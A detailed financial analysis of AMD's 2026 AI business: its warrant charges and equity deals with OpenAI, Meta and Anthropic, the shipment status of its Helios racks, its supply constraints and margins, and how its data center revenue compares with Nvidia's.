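The charge in the third quarter of 2026 was of the second kind, a loss of $1,097 million, or 66 cents per share, from a change in the fair value of AMD's warrant liability, according to Aktiencheck's *AMD* (2026), a German summary of the results. Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, a Swedish report that draws on AMD's quarterly filing, gives the same amount. The commonly reported "about $1.1 billion" is therefore correct, but Reuters' $1.07 billion and the $1.2 billion in Ámbito's *El acuerdo de AMD con Meta y OpenAI* (2026) are not.

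The warrant charge reduced AMD's profit before tax by 37%, from about $2.97 billion to $1.87 billion. A tax benefit of $555 million then raised net profit to $2.43 billion. The charge didn't affect operating profit, which was $2.83 billion and is calculated before gains and losses of this kind. It also didn't affect AMD's $13.4 billion of revenue, including $8.5 billion from its data center business. Any discount for the warrants' original value would already have come off both revenue figures, but AMD's headline results don't show one separately.

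AMD leaves the charge out of the adjusted results it emphasizes to investors. Adjusted earnings were $2.09 per share, compared with $1.46 under standard accounting rules, and the charge is the largest part of the difference. Excluding it is reasonable when judging a single quarter's performance, since no cash left the company and a fall in the share price could reverse some of the loss, but less so over the life of the contracts, because AMD gives up the shares to make the sales.

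Hu gave two reasons for the charge, AMD's higher share price and a change in the estimated chances that OpenAI and Meta will meet their conditions. She expects it to grow as the contracts progress. All 320 million shares would be worth about $173 billion at $540 each, so the first charge is well under 1% of the possible total. A rise in AMD's share price makes the warrants more expensive, which lowers reported profit.

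AMD's share count hasn't gone up yet. Hu said that dilution will begin only after OpenAI and Meta meet the conditions for vesting and exercise, and that AMD expects to say more in 2027 about when that might be.

### AMD's money in its customers

In July, AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, subject to conditions. Its second-quarter filing lists investment commitments of the same size that it expects to complete by the end of 2028. Anthropic said in a November 10 filing that AMD would buy $2.5 billion of its shares in a private placement, a sale separate from its initial public offering, if the offering closed. Observer reported that this purchase would count toward the $5 billion.

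Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to the Associated Press, so the main obstacle to AMD's purchase seems to be gone. But neither company appears to have confirmed that the placement closed, so the evidence so far shows only that AMD agreed to buy the shares.

AMD's investment in Meta is more certain. AMD put $1 billion into Meta's share offering in October 2026 and disclosed the purchase in an October 27 update on the partnership and in its next quarterly filing. AMD therefore owns shares in Meta, which can earn AMD shares by buying GPUs.

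These are large sums for AMD, though not for its customers. Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment company, put AMD's end-of-September net cash at $8.7 billion. The Meta investment and the full Anthropic commitment would use more than two-thirds of that. AMD's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, was only $554 million in the third quarter.

#### Guarantees and leases

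AMD has also guaranteed some commercial partners' lease payments for data centers that will house AI hardware. At the end of June 2026, these guarantees had a maximum exposure of $4.1 billion and terms of up to 15 years. If a partner stops paying its landlord, AMD may have to pay instead. In return, AMD sometimes receives warrants in the partner company.

After the end of the second quarter, AMD also signed long-term data center leases of its own, with total payments of $9.5 billion, starting in 2027 and 2028. It already had $4.5 billion of data center and other property leases that hadn't yet begun. AMD has also promised to rent computing capacity from cloud providers for several years, which it can use itself or pass on to others. In the filing, AMD doesn't name the providers or say whose GPUs they will install.

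Su said on the November earnings call that AMD invests "selectively" with its main partners where it helps to identify data center sites years in advance, so that buildings are ready when new chips arrive. That reason is plausible because power and space are scarce. But if demand for AI computing fell, AMD would lose sales and still owe rent, and it might also have to cover some of its partners' rent.

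### Is AMD paying for its own demand?

Critics describe deals like these as circular because the same companies are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. AMD gives a customer money or shares, the customer buys AMD's GPUs, and the sale looks like growth. In the worst case, customers place orders more because of what AMD gives them than because they need its chips.

On the day of the Meta announcement, BofA Securities analyst Vivek Arya asked Su why AMD had to give away equity if demand was so strong. Su argued that such deals benefit shareholders because they guarantee a certain level of business. She had made a related argument about the OpenAI deal in October 2025, when she stressed that each tranche requires a higher AMD share price. OpenAI therefore gets its full reward only if AMD's other shareholders do well too.

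The price conditions protect shareholders from giving away stock while its price is low, but they don't limit what AMD gives away once the price is high, when the shares cost shareholders more. The final threshold of $600 was more than two and a half times AMD's share price at the start of 2026. By November it was only about 11% above the market price, so the stock had to rise much less for OpenAI and Meta to earn all their shares.

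AMD's existing shareholders have still done well. At $540 a share, their stock was worth about $880 billion, roughly $500 billion more than at the start of the year. If the two contracts produced a third of that increase, they were worth about as much to shareholders as the warrants could cost them. Nobody can measure how much of the increase came from the contracts, because AMD's server CPU sales were also growing fast.

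ABI Research expects that most of the improvements AMD makes to its ROCm software for Meta will also help other customers. A large, demanding buyer can therefore make AMD's GPUs easier to sell to companies that receive no shares. The industry analyst Bob O'Donnell told Reuters that incentives probably played a role in some of the sales, but that customers' desire for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

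The investments in Anthropic and Meta are too small to explain the orders. AMD's $5 billion would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt of Helios racks, while Anthropic plans to install up to two gigawatts and raised around $81 billion from its listing. The warrants, however, could return more than half the cost of the hardware to OpenAI and Meta at recent share prices, so the charge of circularity is much stronger for them than for Anthropic.

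Other chip companies also use shares to win orders. Reuters listed similar arrangements between Cerebras and OpenAI, Marvell and Google, and Qualcomm and Amazon. These deals suggest that the largest buyers can demand equity from almost any chip company that competes with Nvidia. AMD's terms look less unusual by comparison, though they are just as expensive for AMD.

#### A small group of buyers

OpenAI and Meta account for 12 of the 14 gigawatts that AMD's three largest AI customers have announced. Hargreaves Lansdown warned that much of AMD's growth relies on a small group of buyers, which puts extra pressure on AMD to deliver on time and at scale. If one customer is delayed or stops after the first gigawatt, AMD's sales could fall tens of billions of dollars short of expectations.

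Investors raised this soon after the OpenAI deal. AMD replied on its November 2025 earnings call that it was working closely with several other large customers and had planned its supply so that more than one could install GPUs at scale at once, according to Statementdog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). AMD has since added Meta and Anthropic, and Microsoft has begun using Helios. AMD also sells its server CPUs to a much wider range of companies.

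There are still few large GPU buyers, and they share some risks. All of them are spending heavily because they expect demand for AI to keep growing. If it stops growing, several could cut their orders at once, so having five large customers instead of one would protect AMD much less than if their risks were unrelated.

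## September to December 2026: what has shipped

AMD shipped its first production Helios racks in September 2026, meeting the third-quarter target that Lisa Su had given investors in May. By November 3, five large customers had racks running. Neither AMD nor its customers appear to have published a rack count or the installed power, and there is no public evidence of a large deployment yet.

Announcements about new hardware often fail to distinguish between four stages. A product is in production when factories are making the version customers will buy. It is shipping when those units leave for customers and AMD can count them as revenue. It is running at a customer when the customer has installed it and is using it for real work, even if it has only one rack. It is deployed at scale when a customer relies on it for a substantial part of its regular computing, which for the largest buyers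 of Helios means hundreds or thousands of racks.

| Product | In production | Shipping | Running at a customer | Deployed at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios with the MI455X | July 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | No public evidence |
| Venice, large socket (SP7) | May 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | October 2026, inside Helios racks | No public evidence |
| Helion rack | No date published | Due by the end of 2026 | No public evidence | No |
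| Venice, small socket (SP8) | No date published | Due in the first half of 2027 | No | No |
| Verano | No date published | Due in the second half of 2027 | No | No |

### The first Helios racks

Su said on July 23 that Helios was "in full production" and would start shipping at the end of the third quarter, The Straits Times reported. Production can't have been at full speed, because Su still said in AMD's second-quarter results on August 4 that Helios was only beginning to ramp.

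In October, Su told the OCP Global Summit that production shipments had begun in September. According to Asianet Newsable's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand*, the first systems had reached Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and AMD expected to increase production through the fourth quarter and the first half of 2027. AMD therefore met its deadline for first shipments by less than a month.

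On the November 3 earnings call, Su said that AMD had shipped the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that the five customers had quickly brought their first racks online and were running their latest models on them. "In volume" referred to the GPUs, not to complete racks, and GPU shipments run ahead of installed racks because rack builders need the GPUs first. Hsiao (2026), in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*, described the Helios systems only as "first revenue shipments".

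#### What "running" means at Meta and Anthropic

More is public about Meta's Helios racks than about any other customer's. Meta said in late October that its first racks were up and running, according to Wheatley's (2026) *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. (The article calls them "Helion" racks, evidently a slip for Helios.) A week later, Hindustan Times' *AMD forecasts $17 billion fourth-quarter revenue* described the initial systems as "being tested" at Meta. Both descriptions can be true, since a company usually tests a new machine by running its own work on it. But if the racks were still being tested, they may not yet have been serving Meta's users.

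AMD is also due to begin shipping a custom GPU to Meta by the end of 2026. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from July, describes the chip as roughly half an MI455X, with four compute chiplets instead of eight and six memory stacks instead of 12. Meta's infrastructure teams chose it for recommendation systems, which pick the posts and advertisements that users see. According to the report, Meta's newer AI laboratory has no interest in it and would prefer Nvidia's Rubin. Public accounts of Meta's first racks don't specify which GPU the racks contain, so it is unclear whether AMD has begun to deliver the custom version.

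A customer's first racks reveal little about the progress of a large order. Anthropic had Helios racks by October, although TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* noted in July that Anthropic's first gigawatt wasn't due until 2027. The October racks were presumably early systems for preparing its software. OpenAI had its first racks online by early November, as AMD had forecast in July. OpenAI expected to deploy Helios "at massive scale" starting towards the end of the year, but there is no public sign yet that it has.

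A model running on Helios also doesn't necessarily use all 72 GPUs as one machine. Shan and colleagues found in July that the published set-ups for running DeepSeek's models on the MI455X used a single server node. None of the open-source programs they examined could yet spread a model's experts across the rack. AMD had also missed its July target for automatic nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang on the new chip and moved it to October. Large AI laboratories write much of their own software and may have been further ahead, but smaller customers depend on the open-source programs.

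#### The server makers

Most other buyers will get Helios from a server maker. Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others began shipping systems. On December 2, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* still described HPE as "slated to ship" the rack in 2026. The article may only repeat an older announcement, so it is weak evidence of HPE's progress. But no dated report of a first delivery by any of the four companies seems to have appeared by early December.

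### Venice's progress

AMD launched Venice in 2026, as promised. It began revenue shipments in the third quarter and made the large-socket models generally available on November 10. By October, customers were running Venice in Helios racks, each of which contains 18 of the processors.

Su said on the November call that early demand was the strongest for any new EPYC generation. Server makers had committed to more than 240 Venice designs, 20% more than for Turin. Cloud companies were installing Venice in the fourth quarter but planned to offer it to customers only in early 2027. Until then, outsiders can't see how widely these companies have deployed it.

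AMD's strong CPU sales in the third quarter are mostly evidence of demand for the older Turin processor, not for Venice. Su called Turin the most widely deployed EPYC generation in the public cloud, where customers can rent more than 540 types of virtual machine that use it. OpenAI also chose Turin as the host processor for the first systems built around its custom AI chip.

The first Helion racks, which hold up to 144 Venice processors, were also due in the fourth quarter. Su said every major server maker plans to offer the design, but there doesn't seem to be a public report of a customer receiving one.

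### The ramp in AMD's results

AMD's third-quarter revenue exceeded the top of its forecast range, and its fourth-quarter forecast implies a much larger increase. The last column of the table gives AMD's forecast, except for the data center figures, which are calculated below.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth-quarter forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $10.3 billion | $11.5 billion | $13.4 billion | $17 billion, plus or minus 3% |
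| Data center revenue | $5.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $8.5 billion | At least $12.1 billion |
| Data center growth on the year | 57% | 107% | 97% | About 125% |
| Data center share of revenue | 56% | 58% | 64% | About 71% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 55% | 56% | 56% | 55% |

The second quarter's growth looks especially fast partly because US export restrictions had weakened the year-earlier quarter.

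#### CPUs grew faster than GPUs in the third quarter

AMD doesn't publish separate revenue for CPUs and GPUs, but Su said that server CPU sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled from a year earlier. The data center business as a whole grew by 97%, so the rest of it, which is mostly GPUs, must have grown by less than that.

AMD's data center revenue was about $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If CPUs made up half of that, CPU revenue would have been more than $4.3 billion a year later, leaving less than $4.2 billion for GPUs and other products. The equal split is only an illustration, but CPU revenue grew faster than the rest whatever the split was. The record revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore weak evidence for Helios. The racks began shipping only in the last month of that quarter, so most of the GPUs AMD sold in it were probably older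 models.

#### Estimating the number of racks

The fourth-quarter forecast is better evidence. According to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%*, Su expected 2026 data center revenue to be more than double 2025's $16.6 billion. Revenue for the first three quarters was about $21.1 billion, so the fourth quarter has to bring in at least $12.1 billion to meet that forecast. The $3.6 billion increase over the third quarter accounts for the whole increase in AMD's total revenue forecast.

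At the reported price of about $5.25 million each, $3.6 billion would buy about 690 Helios racks, which would hold roughly 50,000 GPUs and draw 170 megawatts. The real number could be higher because AMD receives only part of the price of a rack, or lower because CPU sales are growing too. The estimate suggests that AMD is shipping hundreds of racks in the fourth quarter, about the size of Oracle's planned first installation. Supplying the first gigawatt for both OpenAI and Meta would take about 8,000 racks in total.

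An analyst on the November call referred to roughly three gigawatts of AMD hardware planned for deployment in 2027. If all of it were Helios, that would require 210 to 235 racks a week, about four times the estimated fourth-quarter rate.

Su also forecast that AMD's total revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027, above the 77% analysts had expected. If AMD meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion, and 80% growth would bring it to about $94 billion in 2027. AMD expects the data center business to pass 80% of revenue that year, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)*, which implies at least $75 billion. Su expects server CPU revenue to double. If CPUs make up half of this year's data center revenue, they would bring in about $33 billion next year and leave more than $40 billion for AI. That would comfortably meet AMD's promise of "tens of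 billions", but most of the racks needed to earn it have not yet shipped.

### Was Helios delayed?

In February, SemiAnalysis forecast that mass production of Helios would come in the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied this but didn't give a production volume. Anush Elangovan wrote only that the rack was on target for the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* questioned what "on target" meant, since SemiAnalysis had also predicted low-volume production in the second half of 2026.

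The Next Platform (2026) found the forecast puzzling because AMD had reported its results only weeks earlier without mentioning a delay, and staying silent about one this long could have got it into trouble with the US securities regulator. That was a reasonable argument that AMD knew of no delay at the time, but it didn't rule out manufacturing problems that AMD still expected to solve in time.

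#### The problems SemiAnalysis described in July

Two days after the Helios launch, SemiAnalysis published more detail about the causes. Shan and colleagues reported that production was ramping up slowly and that AMD was having reliability problems with the backplane, the copper connections at the back of the rack. The backplane has 10,368 pairs of wires, 144 for each GPU.

AMD's GPUs also have trouble sending a clean signal over the copper to the switches. Up to 85% of the links need a retimer, a chip that receives a weakened signal and sends out a fresh copy. Each rack needs more than 550 of them, and technicians have to tune them when they start up the rack. Nvidia's equivalent backplane doesn't need retimers.

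Inside the trays, Helios uses loose "flyover" cables that pass above the circuit board. They carry signals better than the board does, but workers have to fit them into a cramped space beside the cooling tubes, and each cable can fail. Nvidia had so much difficulty with similar cables in its GB200 and GB300 racks that it designed the Vera Rubin trays without them. It announced the change too late for AMD to copy it. The backplane and flyover cables together cost about $69,000 per rack, just over 1% of the rack's reported price, but a fault in them can delay the whole rack.

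The same report gave AMD a "great chance of success" in AI accelerators if it could fix the rack's production problems and give its software engineers enough stable GPUs to work on. It still predicted that Vera Rubin would produce tokens at scale before Helios.

#### How the forecasts turned out

SemiAnalysis was probably too pessimistic in forecasting that Helios would not generate production tokens until the second quarter of 2027. Five customers were running models on it by early November 2026. The only doubt is whether those models were serving the public or still being tested.

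Helios shipped in the second half of 2026, as AMD said it would, but the claim about mass production is still unresolved. AMD promised a "significant ramp" in the fourth quarter, and a forecast of at least $3.6 billion in additional data center revenue is hard to explain without one. But if the ramp amounts to about 700 racks in three months, SemiAnalysis could reasonably say that mass production hasn't begun, since Nvidia and its partners were making about 1,000 GB300 racks a week. AMD's fourth-quarter results in early 2027 will show whether it earned the additional revenue, but they may not resolve the disagreement about volume unless AMD also gives a rack count.

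### What limits supply

AMD's customers want more than it can easily make. In May, AMD was already working to increase server CPU supply to meet demand. Su visited TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan in October and afterwards said AMD would increase supply substantially in the coming year. On the November call, an analyst asked whether demand would exceed supply even if AMD could get more components. Su described good relations with suppliers and strong demand, but didn't say AMD could fill every order.

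The first limit is TSMC's newest manufacturing capacity. AMD makes the compute chiplets of both the MI455X and Venice on 2-nanometer processes, while competing AI chips use 3-nanometer ones. AMD avoids competing with Nvidia for 2-nanometer wafers, but it has to divide its supply between its own GPUs and CPUs. That matters more as CPU demand grows. By October, Su expected the server CPU market to exceed $200 billion in 2030, up from the $120 billion AMD had forecast in May.

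Packaging is another constraint. TSMC has to join the MI455X's chiplets and memory into one unit, which Shan and colleagues describe as the largest CoWoS-L package now shipping. Its area is 5.5 times the largest that a chip-making machine can print in one exposure. Larger packages take up more of TSMC's packaging capacity, and a fault at this stage can waste many good chips.

#### Memory

Each Helios rack needs 864 stacks of HBM4, so a gigawatt of racks needs about 3.5 million. Hindustan Times reported that HBM was scarce because of a global memory shortage. The shortage also hurts AMD's other businesses. Higher memory prices slowed PC sales late in the third quarter, and AMD is planning for industry-wide PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027.

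AMD has an advantage in getting HBM4 because its MI455X can use slower memory than Nvidia's Rubin. Each MI455X has 12 stacks, so each data connection has to run at only 7.6 gigabits per second. Rubin has eight stacks and needs 10.7 gigabits per second per connection to reach a similar total bandwidth, so Nvidia has to buy higher-grade parts. Memory makers had to rework their HBM4 to reach that speed, which held back Rubin production until they succeeded. AMD's newer MI450X lacks this advantage.

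AMD's earlier plans gave each MI455X up to one terabyte of low-power memory as a second tier alongside its HBM. The finished Helios rack doesn't have this second tier, and Shan and colleagues believe memory shortages were the reason.

#### Rack parts and electricity

Helios also depends on Broadcom for its retimers and switch chip. No other switch chip on the market can connect the rack in its current form, so AMD can't switch suppliers if Broadcom falls behind.

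Finished racks then need buildings with enough electricity. On the November call, an analyst asked whether customers would have the money and land for the three gigawatts planned for 2027. Su repeated the assurance from May that AMD knew where the GPUs would go. Knowing this reduces the risk of racks sitting in a warehouse, but AMD doesn't control construction or grid connections, and a delay in either could still hold up an installation.

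### Why Helios lowers the gross margin

AMD expects its adjusted gross margin to fall from 56% in the third quarter to about 55% in the fourth. Hargreaves Lansdown attributes the drop to the extra costs of launching new products and to the slightly lower margin on AI chips, which Jean Hu had warned about in May.

Memory probably accounts for part of the lower margin on AI chips. AMD buys the 12 HBM4 stacks in each MI455X from other companies, and memory is currently expensive. Server makers and cloud companies usually buy the memory for an EPYC processor separately, so AMD doesn't pay for it. New chips also tend to have more defects at first, which raises the cost of each working chip.

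The drop of one percentage point is an average over all of AMD's sales, so the drop on the additional revenue alone would be larger. AMD's gross profit was about $7.5 billion in the third quarter, at a 56% margin, and would be about $9.4 billion in the fourth, at 55% of $17 billion. The additional $3.6 billion of revenue would therefore earn about $1.9 billion, a margin of roughly 51%, though rounding in AMD's figures could move that by about four points either way. If the additional revenue includes more CPUs, which earn higher margins, the margin on Helios is lower still.

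AMD can still earn more in total from a product with a lower gross margin. Its data center business had an operating margin of 34% in the third quarter, compared with 15% for PCs and gaming. AMD expects its revenue to grow more than twice as fast as its operating costs in 2027.

AMD's free cash flow has not kept up with its profit. In the second quarter, AMD spent $808 million on property and equipment, more than twice what analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). Free cash flow fell from $1.6 billion that quarter to about $0.6 billion in the third, even though adjusted operating profit rose to a record $3.9 billion. Increasing production quickly tends to have this effect, because a chip company pays for wafers and memory months before its customers pay for the racks.

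## The data center revenue gap between AMD and Nvidia

AMD's data center revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Nvidia's more than doubled from a far higher base. In the latest reported quarters, Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion, about 12.6 times AMD's $8.5 billion. When the quarters compared cover nearly the same months, the gap has not been "roughly seven times" in any quarter since the start of 2025, although some accounts of AMD's 2026 plans give that figure.

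### Seven quarters compared

AMD's quarters follow the calendar, and the table pairs each one with the Nvidia quarter that ended about four weeks later. Nvidia names each fiscal year after the year in which it ends. Its fiscal 2026 ran from late January 2025 to late January 2026, so it covers almost the same months as AMD's 2025.

| AMD quarter | Nvidia quarter ended | AMD data center | Nvidia data center | Ratio | Difference |
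|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | April 2025 | $3.7 billion | $39.2 billion | 10.7 | $35.5 billion |
| Second, 2025 | July 2025 | $3.2 billion | $41.0 billion | 12.6 | $37.8 billion |
| Third, 2025 | October 2025 | $4.3 billion | $51.2 billion | 11.8 | $46.9 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | January 2026 | $5.4 billion | $62.3 billion | 11.5 | $56.9 billion |
| First, 2026 | April 2026 | $5.8 billion | $75.4 billion | 13.0 | $69.6 billion |
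| Second, 2026 | July 2026 | $6.7 billion | $89.0 billion | 13.2 | $82.3 billion |
| Third, 2026 | October 2026 | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion | 12.6 | $99.1 billion |

Most of these figures are published, but three of Nvidia's, for April 2025, July 2025 and April 2026, are calculated from the growth rates Nvidia gave in August 2026 and its fiscal 2026 total of $193.7 billion, which Circlo reports. These three could be off by a few hundred million dollars. The ratios use more precise figures where available, such as the $6.72 billion for AMD's second quarter in Futurum Group's *AMD Q2 FY 2026* (2026).

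Nvidia's data center revenue has ranged from 10.7 to 13.2 times AMD's, and the ratio was higher at the end of the period than at the start. AMD's export problems pushed it up in mid-2025. It rose again in early 2026, when Nvidia's revenue grew by 21% in a quarter and AMD's by only 7%. AMD's growth was lower partly because the previous quarter had included about $390 million of GPU sales in China. Excluding those sales from the previous quarter, AMD's revenue would have grown by about 16%, still less than Nvidia's.

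Nvidia's quarter ends four weeks after AMD's, which slightly increases Nvidia's lead because its sales are rising so fast. Replacing a third of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue with a third of the previous quarter's roughly aligns the dates and lowers the latest ratio from 12.6 to about 11.9.

### Where "seven times" may come from

A published calculation behind the figure is hard to find, but it most likely comes from confusing fiscal years. AMD's data center revenue was $5.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's was about $39.2 billion, or 6.8 times as much, in its first quarter of fiscal 2026, which sounds like the same period but ended in April 2025.

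*Nvidia vs. AMD* (Jadeja, 2026) compares these two quarters in a table, but its figure for Nvidia, $37.8 billion, is too low, so its ratio is 6.5. It also gives AMD's total revenue for the quarter as $6.8 billion instead of $10.3 billion. The same mismatch would have produced a ratio of about six in each of the next two quarters, so the "seven" fits only the first quarter of 2026, which AMD reported in May.

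Two other calculations come close. Webull's *Advanced Micro Devices vs. Nvidia* (2026) lists total revenue of $68.1 billion for Nvidia in the quarter to January 2026 and $10.3 billion for AMD in the quarter to March, a ratio of 6.6. But 44% of AMD's revenue came from PCs, consoles and other products outside the data center. For stock market value, *If Lisa Su Is Right, AMD Could Be as Big as Nvidia* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Nvidia at about $5.5 trillion and AMD at about $730 billion in mid-May, a ratio of 7.6.

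The same article correctly put Nvidia's data center revenue at more than ten times AMD's, based on Nvidia's January quarter, the latest available that month. The ratio was 10.8, and it rose to 13 once Nvidia reported its April quarter.

### What each company counts

Both data center figures include revenue from products other than GPUs. AMD's includes server CPUs, which made up at least half of its total in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's includes networking equipment and its own CPUs.

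According to Multiplayer.it's *I PC costano troppo e la domanda frena* (2026), AMD expects its AI accelerators to bring in more than its server CPUs in the fourth quarter for the first time. The accelerators therefore brought in at most half of the third quarter's $8.5 billion, or about $4.3 billion.

The most recent available breakdown of Nvidia's data center revenue is for the January 2026 quarter, when networking brought in $10.98 billion, about 18% of the total. Networking's share was 16% a quarter earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. If the share has stayed at 18%, the rest of Nvidia's data center business brought in about $88 billion in the latest quarter. The actual figure may be lower because networking had been growing much faster than chips.

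| What the comparison covers | Nvidia | AMD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole companies | $115.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 8.7 |
| Data center businesses | $107.6 billion | $8.5 billion | 12.6 |
| The same, without Nvidia's networking | About $88 billion | $8.5 billion | About 10 |
| Nvidia without networking, AMD without server CPUs | About $88 billion | At most $4.3 billion | About 20 or more |
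| Nvidia's whole data center business, AMD's AI business | $107.6 billion | At most $4.3 billion | 25 or more |

The 12.6 figure correctly compares the size of the two data center businesses. It overstates how well AMD competes with Nvidia in AI hardware, because AMD earns much of its data center revenue by taking server CPU sales from Intel. The last row best matches what AMD is attempting with Helios, since a Helios rack also contains networking.

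An annual estimate shows a similar gap. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that analysts expected AMD's data center GPU revenue to grow 114% in 2026, to $15 billion. That implies about $7 billion in 2025, when Nvidia's data center revenue was almost 28 times as much.

### Why the ratio can fall while the gap grows

The ratio of Nvidia's data center revenue to AMD's falls whenever AMD grows by a higher percentage, but the dollar gap shrinks only when AMD adds more dollars than Nvidia, which is far harder for the smaller company. At a ratio of 12.6, AMD's growth rate must be 12.6 times Nvidia's to keep the gap from widening. If Nvidia grows by 10%, AMD must grow by 126%.

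In the third quarter of 2026, AMD's data center revenue rose 27% from the previous quarter and Nvidia's rose 21%, so the ratio of Nvidia's revenue to AMD's fell from 13.2 to 12.6. But the gap in dollars grew by almost $17 billion, because AMD added $1.8 billion in revenue and Nvidia added $18.6 billion.

Over a full year, AMD lost ground on both measures. Its data center revenue grew 97%, while Nvidia's grew 110%. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calculated that Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue rose by about $56.4 billion in that year. That increase is more than six times AMD's quarterly data center revenue.

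#### The fourth quarter

The ratio should fall much further in the fourth quarter of 2026. AMD expects its data center revenue to rise by about 50%, to $12.8 billion. That is slightly above the $12.1 billion minimum implied by its full-year forecast. Nvidia forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion, of which about $121 billion would come from data centers if they keep their 93% share of its revenue.

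The ratio would then be about 9.4, lower than in any quarter in the table, while the gap would widen to $108 billion. Nvidia's quarter will have an extra week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Scaled to the usual 13 weeks, Nvidia's figure would be about $112 billion, the ratio would be 8.8 and the gap would still be about $99 billion. So if AMD delivers the Helios racks it has promised, it might roughly match Nvidia's growth in dollars for one quarter.

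Most of that improvement would come from AI hardware. If AMD's accelerator revenue passes its CPU revenue, it will exceed $6.4 billion, up from at most $4.3 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue would then be less than 19 times AMD's AI revenue, down from at least 25 times.

#### How long catching up would take

If both companies kept growing at steady rates, the number of quarters until their data center revenue was equal would be:

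ln(current ratio) ÷ ln(AMD's growth factor ÷ Nvidia's growth factor)

At the third quarter's growth rates, 27% for AMD and 21% for Nvidia, AMD would catch up in about 50 quarters (ln(12.6) ÷ ln(1.27 ÷ 1.21)). At the rates forecast for the fourth quarter, 50% and 12%, it would take about nine, but AMD's data center revenue would then have to be almost $300 billion a quarter. One very fast quarter at the start of a new product's sales is therefore a poor basis for predicting when AMD will catch up.

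### Two estimates for 2027

AMD's forecasts for 2027 are a better guide. Su expects total revenue to grow by more than 80% and data centers to account for 80% of that total, according to The Indian Express' *AMD forecast eases AI spending fears as data-center sales surge* (2026). With total revenue of about $52 billion in 2026, data center revenue would be roughly $75 billion in 2027.

At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's revenue is $430 billion a year. Even if it stopped growing now, it would still be 5.7 times AMD's data center revenue in 2027.

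In November, Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth from about 70% to 75%. That fiscal year covers nearly the same months as AMD's 2027.

1. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion if it meets its own fourth-quarter forecast.
2. Growth of 75% brings that to about $741 billion in fiscal 2028.
3. Data centers, at 93% of the total, bring in about $689 billion.

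That is 9.2 times AMD's $75 billion. Nvidia's earlier forecast of 70% would make it 8.9 times.

| Year (AMD's, with Nvidia's closest fiscal year) | AMD data center | Nvidia data center | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16.6 billion | $193.7 billion | 11.7 | $177 billion |
| 2026, with fourth-quarter forecasts | About $34 billion | About $393 billion | 11.6 | $359 billion |
| 2027, from both companies' forecasts | About $75 billion | About $689 billion | 9.2 | $614 billion |

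On these numbers, the ratio between the two companies' data center revenue does not change for 2026 as a whole, and 2027 is the first year AMD clearly gains in relative terms. The dollar gap still grows by more than $250 billion that year.

The two companies' growth forecasts are similar, at "more than 80%" and 75%, but AMD's total includes PCs and consoles, where sales are weak. Its data center business has to grow by about 120% to reach $75 billion. In August, Su similarly said she expected data center revenue to more than double in 2027 (Jacobs, 2026, *AMD's data center business just more than doubled*). AMD has since raised its forecasts. In the November call, Su said AI revenue would grow "even faster than we projected 90 days ago" (quoted by Asianet Newsable).

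AMD may do better than its minimum. If its total revenue doubled and data centers made up 85% of it, its data center revenue would be about $89 billion, and Nvidia's would be 7.8 times as much. For the "seven times" claim to become true in 2027, AMD would need about $98 billion in data center revenue, nearly three times its 2026 figure.

The gap in AI hardware alone would narrow faster. If AMD's AI revenue is a little over $40 billion in 2027, Nvidia's total data center revenue would be about 17 times as large, compared with 28 times AMD's GPU revenue in 2025.

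### Reasons AMD could gain ground

Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts in November that demand still exceeded supply. Customers that can't get enough Nvidia racks have a reason to buy from AMD, even if they would prefer Nvidia's. The largest customers also want a second supplier to strengthen their bargaining position.

Prices may also help AMD. Nvidia has been absorbing higher memory and manufacturing costs to honor existing orders, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the fourth quarter. It plans to introduce new prices in fiscal 2028 to recover some of the lost margin. AMD also pays more for memory, but it has told investors it puts revenue growth ahead of margin, so it could use an Nvidia price rise to win orders.

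Growing demand for inference suits AMD's large-memory GPUs, and AI agents need more CPUs. Ehsan argues that AMD can therefore gain on Nvidia through inference sales and a rising share of a growing CPU market.

CPU sales can raise AMD's revenue a great deal without closing the gap. AMD expects the whole CPU market to reach $220 billion in 2030, according to The Straits Times, which is about half of Nvidia's current annualized data center revenue. Nvidia is also taking part of that market, and Kress expects its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028.

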